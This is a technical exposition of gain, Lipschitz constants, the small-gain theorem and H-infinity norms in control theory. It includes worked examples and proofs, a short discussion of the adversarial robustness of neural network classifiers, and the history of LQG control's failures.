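# Small-gain theorems, H-infinity norms and Lipschitz bounds: from control theory to the robustness of neural networks

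## Gain: how much a system can amplify a disturbance

The gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a disturbance between input and output. Control engineers use gain to prove that machines with feedback, such as amplifiers and aircraft, will behave acceptably even under disturbances that can't be predicted. Machine-learning researchers use a closely related quantity, the Lipschitz constant, to prove that small changes to an image will not change how a neural network classifies it. Both groups want to know the worst effect that a disturbance of limited size can have, whether it is noise at an amplifier's input, a gust on a wing or a faint pattern added to a photograph.

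The engineering side of the subject began with the electronic feedback amplifier that H. S. Black developed in 1927 at Bell Telephone Laboratories. According to *Input–Output Stability*, by Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, Harry Nyquist and Hendrik Bode then developed design tools for linear systems, and researchers extended the ideas to nonlinear systems around 1960. The most important of these researchers was George Zames, whose doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology defined the gain of a system. *The Legacy of George Zames* (1998), a memorial by his friends, says he spent his career on systems for which engineers have only imprecise models.

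Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, gave a practical reason to plan for the worst case instead of the average. Standard filter designs at the time minimized the response to a disturbance with a known spectrum or known statistics. In audio work, though, the disturbance is often an unknown narrow-band signal between 20 and 20,000 hertz. A filter tuned to one assumed spectrum may do badly on the actual signal, so the designer needs a number that bounds the amplification of every such signal.

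### Signals and their size

A signal is a quantity that varies with time, such as a voltage, or a list of such quantities. The usual measure of its size is the energy norm, also called the L2 norm:

‖u‖ = ( ∫₀^∞ |u(t)|² dt )^(1/2)

where |u(t)| is the Euclidean length of the signal's value at time t. A pulse of height 3 that lasts 4 seconds has energy 9 × 4 = 36, and so a norm of 6. A constant signal that never stops has infinite norm. Engineers deal with such signals by cutting them off at a time T, measuring the part before T, and proving bounds that hold for every T.

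Another option is the peak norm, the largest value that |u(t)| reaches, which is 3 for the same pulse. Teel and colleagues recommend it when the constraint is on amplitude. A system can have different gains under different norms, so a gain is meaningful only when its norm is specified. Unless another norm is named, ‖·‖ stands for the energy norm of a signal, or for the Euclidean length of a vector that does not vary in time, such as the list of pixel values in an image.

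### Gain as a worst-case ratio

A system S is a map that assigns an output signal S(u) to each input signal u. Its gain is

γ(S) = sup ‖S(u)‖ / ‖u‖, over all inputs u other than zero.

The symbol sup (supremum) means the smallest number that no ratio exceeds. An ideal amplifier that multiplies its input by α has gain |α|.

A more interesting case is the lag that engineers write as 2/(s+1). It responds to its input with a delay, according to the differential equation dy/dt = −y + 2u, starting from rest. To bound its gain, multiply the equation by y and integrate from 0 to T. The left side becomes y(T)²/2, which cannot be negative, so

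∫₀ᵀ y² dt ≤ 2 ∫₀ᵀ u y dt ≤ 2 ‖u‖ ‖y‖,

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with both norms taken up to time T. Dividing by ‖y‖ gives ‖y‖ ≤ 2‖u‖. The gain is therefore at most 2. It is also no less than 2, as slow inputs show. Hold u at 1 for one second, then switch it off, and the ratio of output norm to input norm is 1.21. Hold it for ten seconds and the ratio is 1.90; for a hundred, 1.99. No input of finite energy reaches 2 exactly, which is why the definition needs a supremum instead of a maximum.

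In a system without memory, the output at each instant is a function f of the input at that instant. If |f(x)| ≤ K|x| for every x, with equality at some nonzero point x*, the gain is exactly K. *Input–output stability*, a set of lecture slides from Lund University's engineering faculty, proves this. Squaring the inequality and integrating shows that the gain is at most K, and an input that equals x* for one second and zero afterwards attains this bound.

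### The gain of a matrix

A matrix A is a memoryless linear system that turns a vector x into Ax. How much it amplifies the Euclidean length of x depends on the direction of x, and the largest amplification is its gain, called the spectral norm ‖A‖. In *Matrix norm*, Boyd and Lall write the squared length of Ax as xᵀ(AᵀA)x. For x of length 1, this expression is greatest when x is an eigenvector of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalue, so ‖A‖ is the square root of that eigenvalue. The square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA are the singular values of A, so ‖A‖ is the largest singular value.

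For the matrix A with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), AᵀA has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25) and eigenvalues 45 and 5, so ‖A‖ = √45 ≈ 6.71. The input (1, 1)/√2 attains this gain, and A sends it to (3, 9)/√2. An engineer who tested the two input channels one at a time would miss this maximum, because A sends (1, 0) to (3, 4) and (0, 1) to (0, 5), both of length 5, and the engineer would measure a gain of 5 each time. In the weakest direction, (1, −1)/√2, the gain is only 2.24. The spread can be much wider, as in a 3-by-2 example that Boyd and Lall work out, where the gain ranges from 0.514 to 9.53.

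Singular values also have the advantage of changing only slightly when A changes slightly, whereas the eigenvalues of A can change much more. Stanford University's *Singular Values and LMIs* (2001) gives a 10-by-10 matrix whose eigenvalues are all zero. Changing a single entry by 10⁻¹⁰ produces eigenvalues of size 0.1 but changes the spectral norm by at most 10⁻¹⁰.

### Incremental gain and the Lipschitz constant

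Gain compares an output with its own input. It does not compare two outputs with each other, and for many purposes that is the comparison that matters. The incremental gain of a system is the largest ratio between the difference of two outputs and the difference of the inputs that produced them:

sup ‖S(u) − S(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖, over all pairs of different inputs u and v.

For a memoryless map f, this number is the Lipschitz constant of f, the smallest L such that ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′. It is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, who first wrote down an inequality of this type in 1864 in a study of Fourier series, and later used it to establish when a differential equation has only one solution (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*).

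For a linear system the two notions coincide, because S(u) − S(v) is the same as S(u − v). The lag has incremental gain 2, and the matrix above has Lipschitz constant 6.71. Nonlinear maps can pull them apart as far as one likes. Consider

f(x) = x sin(x²).

The function f(x) = x sin(x²) has gain 1, because the sine never exceeds 1 in size and so |f(x)| ≤ |x|, with equality whenever x² is an odd multiple of π/2. Its slope, sin(x²) + 2x² cos(x²), takes arbitrarily large values as x grows, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite. For example, the output is 0 near x = 25.066 and about 25.098 near x = 25.098. A change of about 0.03 in the input therefore changes the output by about 25, an amplification of roughly 800, although neither output is larger than its input.

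Between −1 and 1, however, the slope of the same function stays below 1.93. A Lipschitz constant over all inputs is called global, and one over a region is called local. The definition of a local constant varies slightly. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) fixes one of the two points at a chosen input and varies only the other over the region, which can give a smaller constant.

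Zames built his theory on the incremental notion. Chen, Khong and Sepulchre (2025), in *Soft and Hard Scaled Relative Graphs for Nonlinear Feedback Stability*, follow him in calling a system stable only if both its gain and its incremental gain are finite, because a usable system must not react critically to a slight change of input. Sepulchre, Chaffey and Forni (2022), in *On the incremental form of dissipativity*, describe how nonlinear control in the 1980s and 1990s turned instead to the stability of a single equilibrium, which concerns only deviations from that state. They attribute part of the renewed interest in incremental properties to optimization and machine learning.

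### Why a classifier needs the incremental notion

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers without loops. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b of constants called biases, and applies an activation function to each resulting number. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually omits the activation. In an image classifier, it outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

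A ReLU network with two hidden neurons can compute the absolute value |x|. One neuron computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(−x), and the output layer adds them. Like every ReLU network, this one is piecewise linear. Its slope is −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) gives the Lipschitz constant of a single-output ReLU network as the length of the largest gradient among its linear pieces, so the constant for |x| is 1.

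With two pieces, the rule is easy to check by eye, but a large network has far too many pieces to inspect one by one. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan, 2020) proves that it is hard even to approximate the constant to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs. In practice, people therefore look for a Lipschitz bound, a number proved to be at least as large as the constant, and accept some overestimation.

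An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to alter the network's output. On an image it can be too faint to see. Brau and colleagues describe it as the worst-case version of noise and credit its discovery to two independent groups, one led by Battista Biggio and the other by Christian Szegedy. Such a change takes little computation to find, but random noise rarely produces one, so testing a network with random noise reveals little about how the network responds to adversarial perturbations.

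Plain gain does not protect against such a perturbation, because it relates every output to the zero input, which for an image classifier is a black picture. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with intensities between 0 and 1, is a vector of 3,072 numbers with length up to 55.4. If we know only that the map from image to scores has gain 1, the score vector of a bright image can be any vector up to about that length, and so can the score vector of its nearest neighbour. A Lipschitz constant of 1 guarantees that a perturbation of length 0.1 moves the score vector by at most 0.1. Biases can also make plain gain infinite. The map x + 1 has infinite gain because its output is nonzero when its input is zero, yet it never changes the distance between two points. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that a system sends zero to zero, and note that they can drop this assumption when they consider only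 incremental properties.

The Lipschitz constant here describes the classifier's scores, not the predicted label. The label jumps at the boundary between two classes, however small the step across, so no classifier that can predict more than one class is Lipschitz in its labels. The scores change continuously, and the prediction cannot change until one score overtakes another.

### Gains along a chain

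Suppose the output of one system S₁ is the input of a second, S₂. Applying the definition of gain twice gives

‖S₂(S₁(u))‖ ≤ γ(S₂) ‖S₁(u)‖ ≤ γ(S₂) γ(S₁) ‖u‖.

The gain of a chain of systems is at most the product of their individual gains, a property called submultiplicativity. The same argument applied to differences shows that this bound also holds for incremental gains and Lipschitz constants. Zames saw this as one of the advantages of gain, because the quadratic norm that rival methods minimized is hard to estimate for a product of systems.

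The rule bounds the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1 and a bias does not affect differences, so a layer's constant is at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix. The network's constant is therefore at most the product of those norms. The product can be large even when each norm is modest. For example, fifty layers with norm 1.1 give a bound of about 117.

The product of the gains can also be far too high. If one matrix doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, each has spectral norm 2 and the product is 4. But together they return every vector unchanged, so the true gain is 1. The product equals the true gain only if the input that the first system amplifies most comes out in a direction that the second amplifies most.

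Avoiding this waste requires examining the components together, and the standard tool for that is the linear matrix inequality (LMI). An LMI is the requirement that a symmetric matrix whose entries depend linearly on some unknowns have no negative eigenvalues (or no positive ones). For example, the matrix with rows (t, 3) and (3, t) has eigenvalues t − 3 and t + 3, so it has no negative eigenvalues exactly when t is at least 3. If we replace the upper 3 with a matrix Z, the lower 3 with Zᵀ, and each t with t times an identity matrix, the condition holds exactly when t is at least ‖Z‖.

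The problem of minimizing a linear expression subject to LMIs is called a semidefinite program (SDP). Minimizing t for the 2-by-2 matrix above gives its spectral norm, 6.71. An SDP is a roundabout way to compute the norm of a known matrix, but if the entries of Z contain unknowns, it also finds the values that minimize the norm. Any weighted average of two solutions of an LMI is also a solution, so a solver cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best. According to Stanford University's notes, the algorithms can also prove that no solution exists.

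### Feedback loops

In the standard feedback loop that Teel and colleagues describe, the first system receives an outside signal d₁ plus the output of the second, and the second receives an outside signal d₂ plus the output of the first. A signal that enters at either point can travel round the loop repeatedly. The equations for the loop may also have no solution. For example, if both systems output exactly what they receive, a solution exists only when d₁ + d₂ = 0.

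A system made of stable parts can itself be unstable. On its own, the lag dy/dt = −y + 2u is stable and at most doubles the norm of its input. If its output is added back to its input, so that u = d + y, where d is the disturbance, the equation becomes dy/dt = y + 2d. Even a brief disturbance then makes the output grow like eᵗ indefinitely. Zames's small-gain theorem gives a condition on the gains around a loop that is sufficient, though not always necessary, to rule out such growth.

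## The small-gain theorem

According to the small-gain theorem, a feedback loop is stable if the product of its components' gains, the loop gain, is less than one. In the standard loop, let e₁ and e₂ be the total inputs of the components S₁ and S₂, and let y₁ and y₂ be their outputs:

e₁ = d₁ + y₂, with y₁ = S₁(e₁)

e₂ = d₂ + y₁, with y₂ = S₂(e₂)

The theorem has three premises:

- The loop is well-posed, meaning that for every pair of outside signals d₁ and d₂ these equations have exactly one solution, with finite energy up to any finite time.
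- Both components have finite gains, γ₁ and γ₂.
- The loop gain γ₁γ₂ is less than one.

If all three hold, outside signals of finite energy produce only signals of finite energy in the loop, and

‖e₁‖ ≤ (‖d₁‖ + γ₂‖d₂‖) / (1 − γ₁γ₂).

Swapping the indices gives the bound on e₂, and the output y₁ is at most γ₁ times as large as e₁. The components can be nonlinear and time-varying. An engineer who trusts the two gains can apply the theorem without knowing the components' equations.

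### Proof

The proof takes a few lines, and KTH's *EL2620 Nonlinear Control* (2010), a set of lecture slides from Stockholm, gives the core of it. Write ‖·‖_T for the norm of a signal up to time T. The triangle inequality and the gain of S₂ give

‖e₁‖_T ≤ ‖d₁‖_T + ‖y₂‖_T ≤ ‖d₁‖_T + γ₂‖e₂‖_T.

The same two steps at the other junction give ‖e₂‖_T ≤ ‖d₂‖_T + γ₁‖e₁‖_T. Substituting this into the first line,

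‖e₁‖_T ≤ ‖d₁‖_T + γ₂‖d₂‖_T + γ₁γ₂‖e₁‖_T.

We subtract the last term from both sides and divide by 1 − γ₁γ₂, which is positive. This gives the stated bound, but with all norms taken only up to time T. The right side can only grow if we replace the norms of d₁ and d₂ with their values over all time. It then no longer depends on T, so the bound holds as T goes to infinity.

The cut-off at T makes the subtraction valid. Until the proof is complete, e₁ might have infinite energy, and the inequality ∞ ≤ c + 0.8 × ∞ is true but gives no bound. Well-posedness guarantees that the norm of e₁ up to a finite time T is finite.

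The proof also assumes that each gain bound holds up to every time T, not only for whole signals. This is automatic if the component is causal, meaning that its output up to time T does not depend on its input after T. Without causality, the conclusion can fail. For example, a component that outputs half of what its input will be one second later has a gain of at most 0.5 over whole signals. If its output returns directly to its input and there is no disturbance, the loop equation is e(t) = e(t + 1)/2. Zero is a solution, but so is 2ᵗ, which grows without bound.

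Nagira, Hosoe and Hagiwara explain in *Causality of General Input-Output Systems and Extended Small-Gain Theorem* that Zames defined gain through truncated signals and did not assume causality, while later writers defined gain on whole signals and assumed causal components. Zames's definition can give a far larger gain than the later one for some unusual systems, such as those that allow several outputs for one input.

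### Well-posedness

The theorem bounds solutions but does not guarantee that they exist, even when the loop gain is below one. The loop of two identity maps in the previous section has no solution for most disturbances, but its loop gain is exactly one, so the theorem does not apply to it. For an example with a smaller gain, let S₁ be the identity and let S₂ halve any number between −1 and 1 and replace every other number with zero. The gains are 1 and 0.5, so the loop gain is 0.5. With d₂ = 0, a constant disturbance d₁ = 0.8 requires a number e with e = 0.8 + S₂(e). If e lies between −1 and 1, the equation gives e = 1.6, which is outside that range. If e lies outside the range, the equation gives e = 0.8, which is inside it. The loop therefore has no solution for this disturbance.

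A physical feedback loop always responds to a disturbance in some way, so if its equations have no solution, the model is defective. Zames asked what properties a feedback model needs to avoid this problem. According to *The Legacy of George Zames*, he found the answer in generalized forms of delay and attenuation, and his paper was the first fundamental treatment of what engineers now call well-posedness.

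### The incremental version

If the product of the components' *incremental* gains is below one, a solution must exist. Chaffey, Kharitenko and colleagues (2024), in *A homotopy theorem for incremental stability*, prove this for finite-energy signals. With d₂ = 0, the loop equation is

e = d₁ + S₂(S₁(e)).

Call the right side K(e). For any two signals e and e′, the definition of incremental gain gives

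‖K(e) − K(e′)‖ ≤ γ₁γ₂ ‖e − e′‖,

where γ₁ and γ₂ are now incremental gains. Since their product is below one, K always moves two signals closer together by at least a fixed factor. Mathematicians call such a map a contraction. The contraction-mapping theorem, due to Stefan Banach, guarantees that K has exactly one fixed point, a signal with K(e) = e, and that signal is the solution of the loop. The theorem also supplies a way to find it: start from any guess and apply K repeatedly. If the product is 0.8, each pass changes the guess by at most 80 percent as much as the pass before, and after twenty passes the changes are down to about 1 percent of the first.

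The halving map in the last example escapes this theorem because it jumps at 1 and −1, which makes its incremental gain infinite.

The steps of the earlier proof, applied to the difference between two solutions, give

‖e − e′‖ ≤ ‖d₁ − d₁′‖ / (1 − γ₁γ₂).

Similar disturbances therefore produce similar responses, which plain gain cannot guarantee. Chaffey and colleagues consider only signals of finite energy, so they don't need to assume causality, but their theorem also doesn't rule out a runaway solution such as 2ᵗ when a component depends on the future.

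The product must be strictly less than one, as an example from Chaffey and colleagues shows. The function arctan(x) always brings two different numbers closer together, but the ratio of their new distance to their old one approaches 1 near zero, so its incremental gain is 1. If we feed its output back and add it to a disturbance d, its input e satisfies e = d + arctan(e). Near zero, e − arctan(e) is about e³/3, so e is about the cube root of 3d. A disturbance of 0.001 produces an e of about 0.145, and a disturbance of 0.000001 produces one of about 0.0144, an amplification of more than 14,000. The amplification grows without bound as d shrinks, so the incremental gain of the loop is infinite.

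### The lag in a loop

The lag 2/(s+1) has gain 2. Put it in a loop with any component of gain 0.4. The loop gain is 0.8, and with d₂ = 0 the theorem gives

‖y₁‖ ≤ 2‖d₁‖ / (1 − 0.8) = 10‖d₁‖.

The factor of 5 from the division is the sum of the series 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, with one term for each trip the disturbance makes around the loop. The lag contributes the remaining factor of 2.

No smaller bound holds for every component of gain 0.4. If the component multiplies its input by 0.4, the lag's equation becomes dy/dt = −y + 2(d + 0.4y) = −0.2y + 2d. Multiplying by y and integrating, as in the previous section, shows that the gain from d to y is at most 2/0.2 = 10, and sufficiently slow disturbances are amplified by a factor arbitrarily close to 10.

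Now reverse the sign, so that the component subtracts k times the lag's output from its input. The equation becomes dy/dt = −(1 + 2k)y + 2d. This loop is stable for every k ≥ 0, with gain 2/(1 + 2k), so stronger feedback makes it less sensitive to disturbances. But its loop gain is 2k, and the theorem's bound moves the other way:

| Feedback strength k | Loop gain | Bound from the theorem | True gain |
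|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | 100 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | none | 1.00 |
| 5 | 10 | none | 0.18 |

The theorem gives no bound for k ≥ 0.5 because multiplying by 0.5 and multiplying by −0.5 have the same gain. With positive feedback of 0.5, the equation is dy/dt = 2d. After a brief push, the output stays at a constant nonzero value forever, so its energy is infinite. A theorem that uses only the two gains cannot show that the loop with negative feedback is stable, because the same argument would apply to this unstable loop.

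Gain also does not measure phase, the shift in timing between a sine wave that enters a system and the one that comes out. A pure delay has gain 1, so adding one to the loop leaves the loop gain unchanged. When k is below 0.5, the loop therefore stays stable however long the delay. At k = 5, a delay of about 0.17 seconds is enough to destroy stability, because a sine wave of about 1.6 cycles per second then returns around the loop at its original size and in step with itself, so it never dies out. An engineer who is unsure about delays may want this caution, but for one who knows that the loop has none, the small-gain condition is stricter than necessary.

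A similar example from KTH has two lags in series, 2/(s+1)², whose gain is also 2. Under negative feedback of strength K, this loop is also stable for every K ≥ 0, but the small-gain theorem again guarantees stability only for K below 0.5. The circle criterion, which also uses the sign and phase of the linear part, guarantees stability up to K = 4, even for nonlinear feedback whose strength varies between 0 and K. Integral quadratic constraints, covered below, are a more general way to use the information that the small-gain theorem ignores.

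### Sandberg, Zames and coarse information

Zames took the idea of using contraction mappings from a graduate course that the mathematician Isadore Singer taught at MIT, and applied it in his 1960 thesis to show when a feedback loop has exactly one solution. In 1964 I. W. Sandberg of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a closely related stability result for a negative feedback loop with a linear component K and a nonlinear component Q. His method subtracts x times the input of Q from its output, for a chosen number x, and changes K to compensate. If the product of the two resulting gains is below one, the response has finite energy. With x = 0 this is the small-gain condition, while other choices of x keep some of the information about sign.

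The general theorem appeared two years later in Zames (1966), *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*. Engineers can use Nyquist's criterion to determine whether a linear feedback loop is stable from how much it amplifies and delays signals. Zames wanted to show that similar considerations govern loops whose components may be nonlinear or vary with time. His first theorem is the small-gain theorem, and he also proved an incremental version, which replaces boundedness with continuity. Two more theorems in the paper use conditions called conicity and positivity, which restrict more than the size of a component's output relative to its input.

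At the end of the paper, Zames remarked that it seems possible to assess how a system will behave "from only coarse information", perhaps without knowing its internal structure. The chapter by Teel and colleagues gives an example of how this is useful. Engineers often design a controller as if the actuator, the motor or valve that carries out its commands, responded instantly. A real actuator lags by some time ε. The lag creates an error that disturbs the system, the disturbance changes the next command, and the changing command creates more error. The gain of this loop is proportional to ε, so the design remains stable if the actuator is fast enough.

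A simple example is the unstable system dx/dt = x + v, which the command v = −2x would stabilize if the actuator were perfect. Suppose instead that v lags behind the command, following ε dv/dt = −v − 2x. The gain from the actuator error to the command's rate of change is 2, and the gain from that rate back to the error is ε, so the theorem guarantees stability for ε below 0.5 seconds. An exact calculation gives a limit of 1 second, twice as large. However, that calculation requires the actuator's equation, while the theorem needs only the actuator's gain from the command's rate of change to the error.

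The remark had little effect at first. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recall that in 1975 control theorists still saw the small-gain theorem as an "exotic plaything" for specialists in nonlinear systems. Control theorists began applying it to uncertain linear systems, where a converse also holds, in the work that led to H-infinity control.

### Separating the graphs

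The theorem also has a geometric form. The graph of S₁ is the set of its input–output pairs (e₁, y₁). The inverse graph of S₂ is the set of pairs (y₂, e₂), with the output written first. In a loop without disturbances, y₂ = e₁ and e₂ = y₁, so the two pairs are identical. Any nonzero pair that belongs to both graphs can therefore circulate in the loop without external input. With disturbances, (e₁, y₁) differs from (y₂, e₂) by (d₁, −d₂).

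Suppose that a large pair in the inverse graph lies close to some pair in the graph of S₁. The difference between them is a small disturbance that produces a large signal. Teel and colleagues turn this observation into a condition for stability. A well-posed loop is stable if and only if a bound on the distance from a pair in the inverse graph to the graph of S₁ implies a bound on the size of that pair. Because exact graphs and the distances between them are hard to describe, in practice engineers show that each graph lies inside a simple region and then check that the regions are far enough apart.

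For the small-gain theorem, the regions are cones. We can picture each signal as a single number, with the lag's input u on the horizontal axis and its output y on the vertical axis. Since the lag has gain 2, its graph lies in the cone |y| ≤ 2|u|. The inverse graph of a component with gain 0.4 lies in the cone |u| ≤ 0.4|y|. The two cones meet only at the origin. At the height y = 1, the component's cone ends at u = 0.4 and the lag's cone begins at u = 0.5. A lag output of 1 therefore requires a disturbance d₁ of at least 0.1, which matches the amplification of 10 found above. If the component's gain rises to 0.5, the edges of the cones coincide.

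The picture also shows the trouble with negative feedback. A component that multiplies by −k has the line u = −ky as its inverse graph. This line slopes the opposite way from the lag's line, y = 2u, so the two meet only at the origin, whatever the value of k. But the component's cone contains u = ky as well as u = −ky, and at k = 0.5 the line u = ky coincides with the lag's line, which is on the boundary of the lag's cone.

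Safonov and Fan trace the general form of this idea to Safonov's 1977 doctoral thesis at MIT. In it, Safonov treated computing a separation between graphs as the basic problem of robust stability, with the small-gain theorem and Zames's conic and positivity conditions as special cases. Another special case is Aleksandr Lyapunov's method, which proves stability with an energy-like function that decreases over time.

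### Nonlinear gain functions

Some components have no finite gain but still produce bounded outputs from bounded inputs. A device that squares its input turns 1 into 1 and 100 into 10,000, so no single factor bounds its amplification. Such a component can instead be described by a gain function, a continuous, nondecreasing function γ with γ(0) = 0 that satisfies ‖S(u)‖ ≤ γ(‖u‖) for every input u. For the squaring device and the peak norm, γ(r) = r². An ordinary gain is the special case in which γ is linear.

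The condition that γ₂(γ₁(r)) < r for every positive r is too weak to replace γ₁γ₂ < 1, although it is the natural candidate and ensures that a signal shrinks on every trip around the loop. In the loop e = d + e²/(1 + e), with positive signals, the signal shrinks on each trip because e²/(1 + e) is less than e. It shrinks by e/(1 + e), which is always less than 1, and the loop equation requires the disturbance d to equal this amount. A disturbance of 0.9 therefore gives e = 9, one of 0.99 gives e = 99, and a disturbance of 1 has no solution.

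Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994), in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, therefore require a margin that grows without limit. They replace each γᵢ(r) with a larger function,

γᵢ*(r) = γᵢ(r) + ρᵢ(γᵢ(r)),

where ρᵢ is zero at zero, strictly increasing and unbounded, and they require γ₂*(γ₁*(r)) ≤ r. They credit the condition to Iven Mareels and David Hill and add the effect of a system's starting state, which the earlier version had left implicit. If the inequality holds only for r above some threshold, the theorem still bounds the outputs, but it no longer guarantees that they settle to zero when the outside signals are zero. For certain systems the designer can also choose a feedback law that produces almost any desired gain function, and so make the condition hold.

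An example from Teel and colleagues becomes easy to follow with the lag in it. Suppose that the lag's input passes through a limiter, which cuts off everything beyond ±1. In the peak norm the lag's gain is also 2, so an input with peak r produces an output x with a peak of at most 2r, and never more than 2. Let a second component respond to x with a signal z according to

dz/dt = −z + ε(exp(|x|) − 1),

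and feed z back into the limiter. The exponential has no finite gain, so the ordinary theorem does not apply. The gain functions are 2 min(r, 1) for the limited lag and ε(exp(r) − 1) for the second component. A trip around the loop therefore turns a peak of r at the limiter into at most ε(exp(2 min(r, 1)) − 1). The tightest point is r = 1, where the condition becomes ε(e² − 1) < 1, or ε < 0.157.

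Above that value, a large enough disturbance can push the loop into a state where it stays after the disturbance ends. At ε = 0.2, for instance, x = 2 produces z = 1.28, which the limiter cuts to 1, and an input of 1 holds the lag at x = 2.

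## The H-infinity norm and control designed for the worst disturbance

If we feed a sine wave into a stable linear system, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different height and a shift in timing. The H-infinity norm is the largest factor by which the system multiplies the height, over all frequencies. It equals the system's energy gain.

The expression 2/(s+1) for the lag contains this factor. Engineers write s for the operation d/dt, so dy/dt = −y + 2u becomes (s + 1)y = 2u. The ratio of y to u is the transfer function, G(s) = 2/(s+1). Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, gives the frequency response at ω radians per second. This is a complex number whose size is the ratio of the heights and whose angle is the phase shift. For the lag, |G(jω)| = 2/√(1 + ω²), which peaks at 2 for very slow waves and approaches zero for fast ones.

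With several inputs and outputs, G(jω) is a matrix, and its largest singular value σ_max takes the place of the absolute value:

‖G‖∞ = sup σ_max(G(jω)), over all frequencies ω.

The name "H-infinity" comes from a space of functions that the mathematician G. H. Hardy introduced. Kwakernaak (1993), in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, calls the name somewhat unfortunate, because engineers need only the idea of a peak value.

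### Why the peak equals the energy gain

The link is Parseval's theorem, which says that we can add up a signal's energy over frequencies instead of over time:

∫ |u(t)|² dt = (1/2π) ∫ |û(jω)|² dω.

Here û is the Fourier transform of u, which measures how much of each frequency the signal contains. The system multiplies each frequency by G(jω), so the output's transform is G(jω)û(jω). Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), in *Feedback Control Theory*, use this to bound the output:

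‖y‖² = (1/2π) ∫ |G(jω)|² |û(jω)|² dω ≤ ‖G‖∞² ‖u‖².

The gain is therefore at most ‖G‖∞. Concentrating the input's energy near the peak frequency brings the ratio arbitrarily close to this bound. The lag's peak is at frequency zero, so only long, slow inputs brought its ratio near 2.

The gain equals the peak only for stable systems, so an engineer has to establish stability before reading a gain from the peak. When we added the lag's output back to its input, the equation became dy/dt = y + 2d, with transfer function 2/(s−1). The function's size at s = jω is also 2/√(1 + ω²), with a peak of 2, but the system's gain is infinite.

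### The H2 norm

The H2 norm replaces the peak with a kind of average over frequencies:

‖G‖₂ = ( (1/2π) ∫ |G(jω)|² dω )^(1/2).

The H-infinity and H2 norms differ most for systems that resonate. A weight on a spring with little friction has the transfer function 1/(s² + 0.2s + 1) from force to position. Its H-infinity norm, the peak of its frequency response, is about 5.03, at a frequency of 0.99, and its H2 norm is about 1.58. If we halve the friction, the peak doubles to about 10.0 but the H2 norm rises only to about 2.24, because the peak becomes narrower as it grows.

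The H2 norm measures the response to a known kind of input. It is the energy norm of the output after a single sharp kick, and the root-mean-square output when the input is white noise, which contains all frequencies equally. The H-infinity norm is the right measure of output energy when the input could be any signal of limited energy. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum show that the H2 norm also equals the gain from energy norm to peak norm, so it determines how far the weight can move under a force of limited energy. If the peak force is limited instead, the gain to peak movement is a third number, about 6.39.

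### Computing the norm

Evaluating the frequency response at many frequencies can miss a narrow peak. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum set an exercise with the system 1/(s² + 10⁻⁶s + 1), whose peak is a million. If the nearest test frequency is 0.005 away from the peak, the largest value found is about 100.

A more reliable method starts from the system's equations in the form dx/dt = Ax + Bu, y = Cx, where x is the state, a list of internal variables such as positions and speeds. For a guess γ, form the matrix with block rows

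(A, BBᵀ/γ²) and (−CᵀC, −Aᵀ).

If A is stable, the norm is below γ exactly when no eigenvalue of this matrix lies on the imaginary axis. An eigenvalue jω means that the response at frequency ω has a singular value equal to γ. For the lag, with A = −1, B = 2 and C = 1, the eigenvalues satisfy λ² = 1 − 4/γ², so they lie on the imaginary axis exactly when γ is at most 2. For the weight on the spring and γ = 5, the eigenvalues are ±j and ±0.98j, so the response exceeds 5 between the frequencies 0.98 and 1.

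A bisection method can use this test to compute the norm. It starts with a lower and an upper bound, tests the midpoint, keeps the half of the interval that contains the norm, and repeats. Twenty tests narrow the interval by a factor of about a million.

The bounded real lemma expresses the same condition as an LMI. It states that A is stable and ‖G‖∞ < γ if and only if there is a symmetric matrix P with positive eigenvalues for which the matrix with block rows

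(AᵀP + PA + CᵀC, PB) and (BᵀP, −γ²I)

has only negative eigenvalues. To see why such a P proves the bound, multiply the matrix on both sides by the vector (x, u). The result is

d(xᵀPx)/dt + |y|² − γ²|u|² ≤ 0.

Integrating the inequality from rest gives ‖y‖ ≤ γ‖u‖, since xᵀPx cannot be negative. We can think of xᵀPx as stored energy, and the inequality then says that the system never releases more energy than it has received. For the lag, P = 1 and γ = 2 make the left side −(y − 2u)², which is never positive. The converse, that a suitable P exists whenever the norm is below γ, is harder to prove.

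The matrix depends linearly on both P and γ², so finding the smallest γ is a semidefinite program. This lets an engineer compute the norm without evaluating the system at individual frequencies.

### The failures of LQG control

In the early 1970s, theorists had high hopes for linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. It assumes an accurate linear model and random disturbances with known statistics. It minimizes the average of a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands, which in modern terms means minimizing an H2 norm. An LQG controller consists of a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements, and a fixed gain that turns the estimate into commands.

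Safonov and Fan describe how LQG disappointed its supporters on realistic problems. In a classified study, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made it surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft recommended "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify the theoretical design. Safonov and Fan blame both failures on inadequate attention to stability margins, the amounts by which a system can differ from its model before the loop becomes unstable. This is a participant's account, since Safonov wrote his thesis under Michael Athans, the leading advocate of LQG who set out to repair it.

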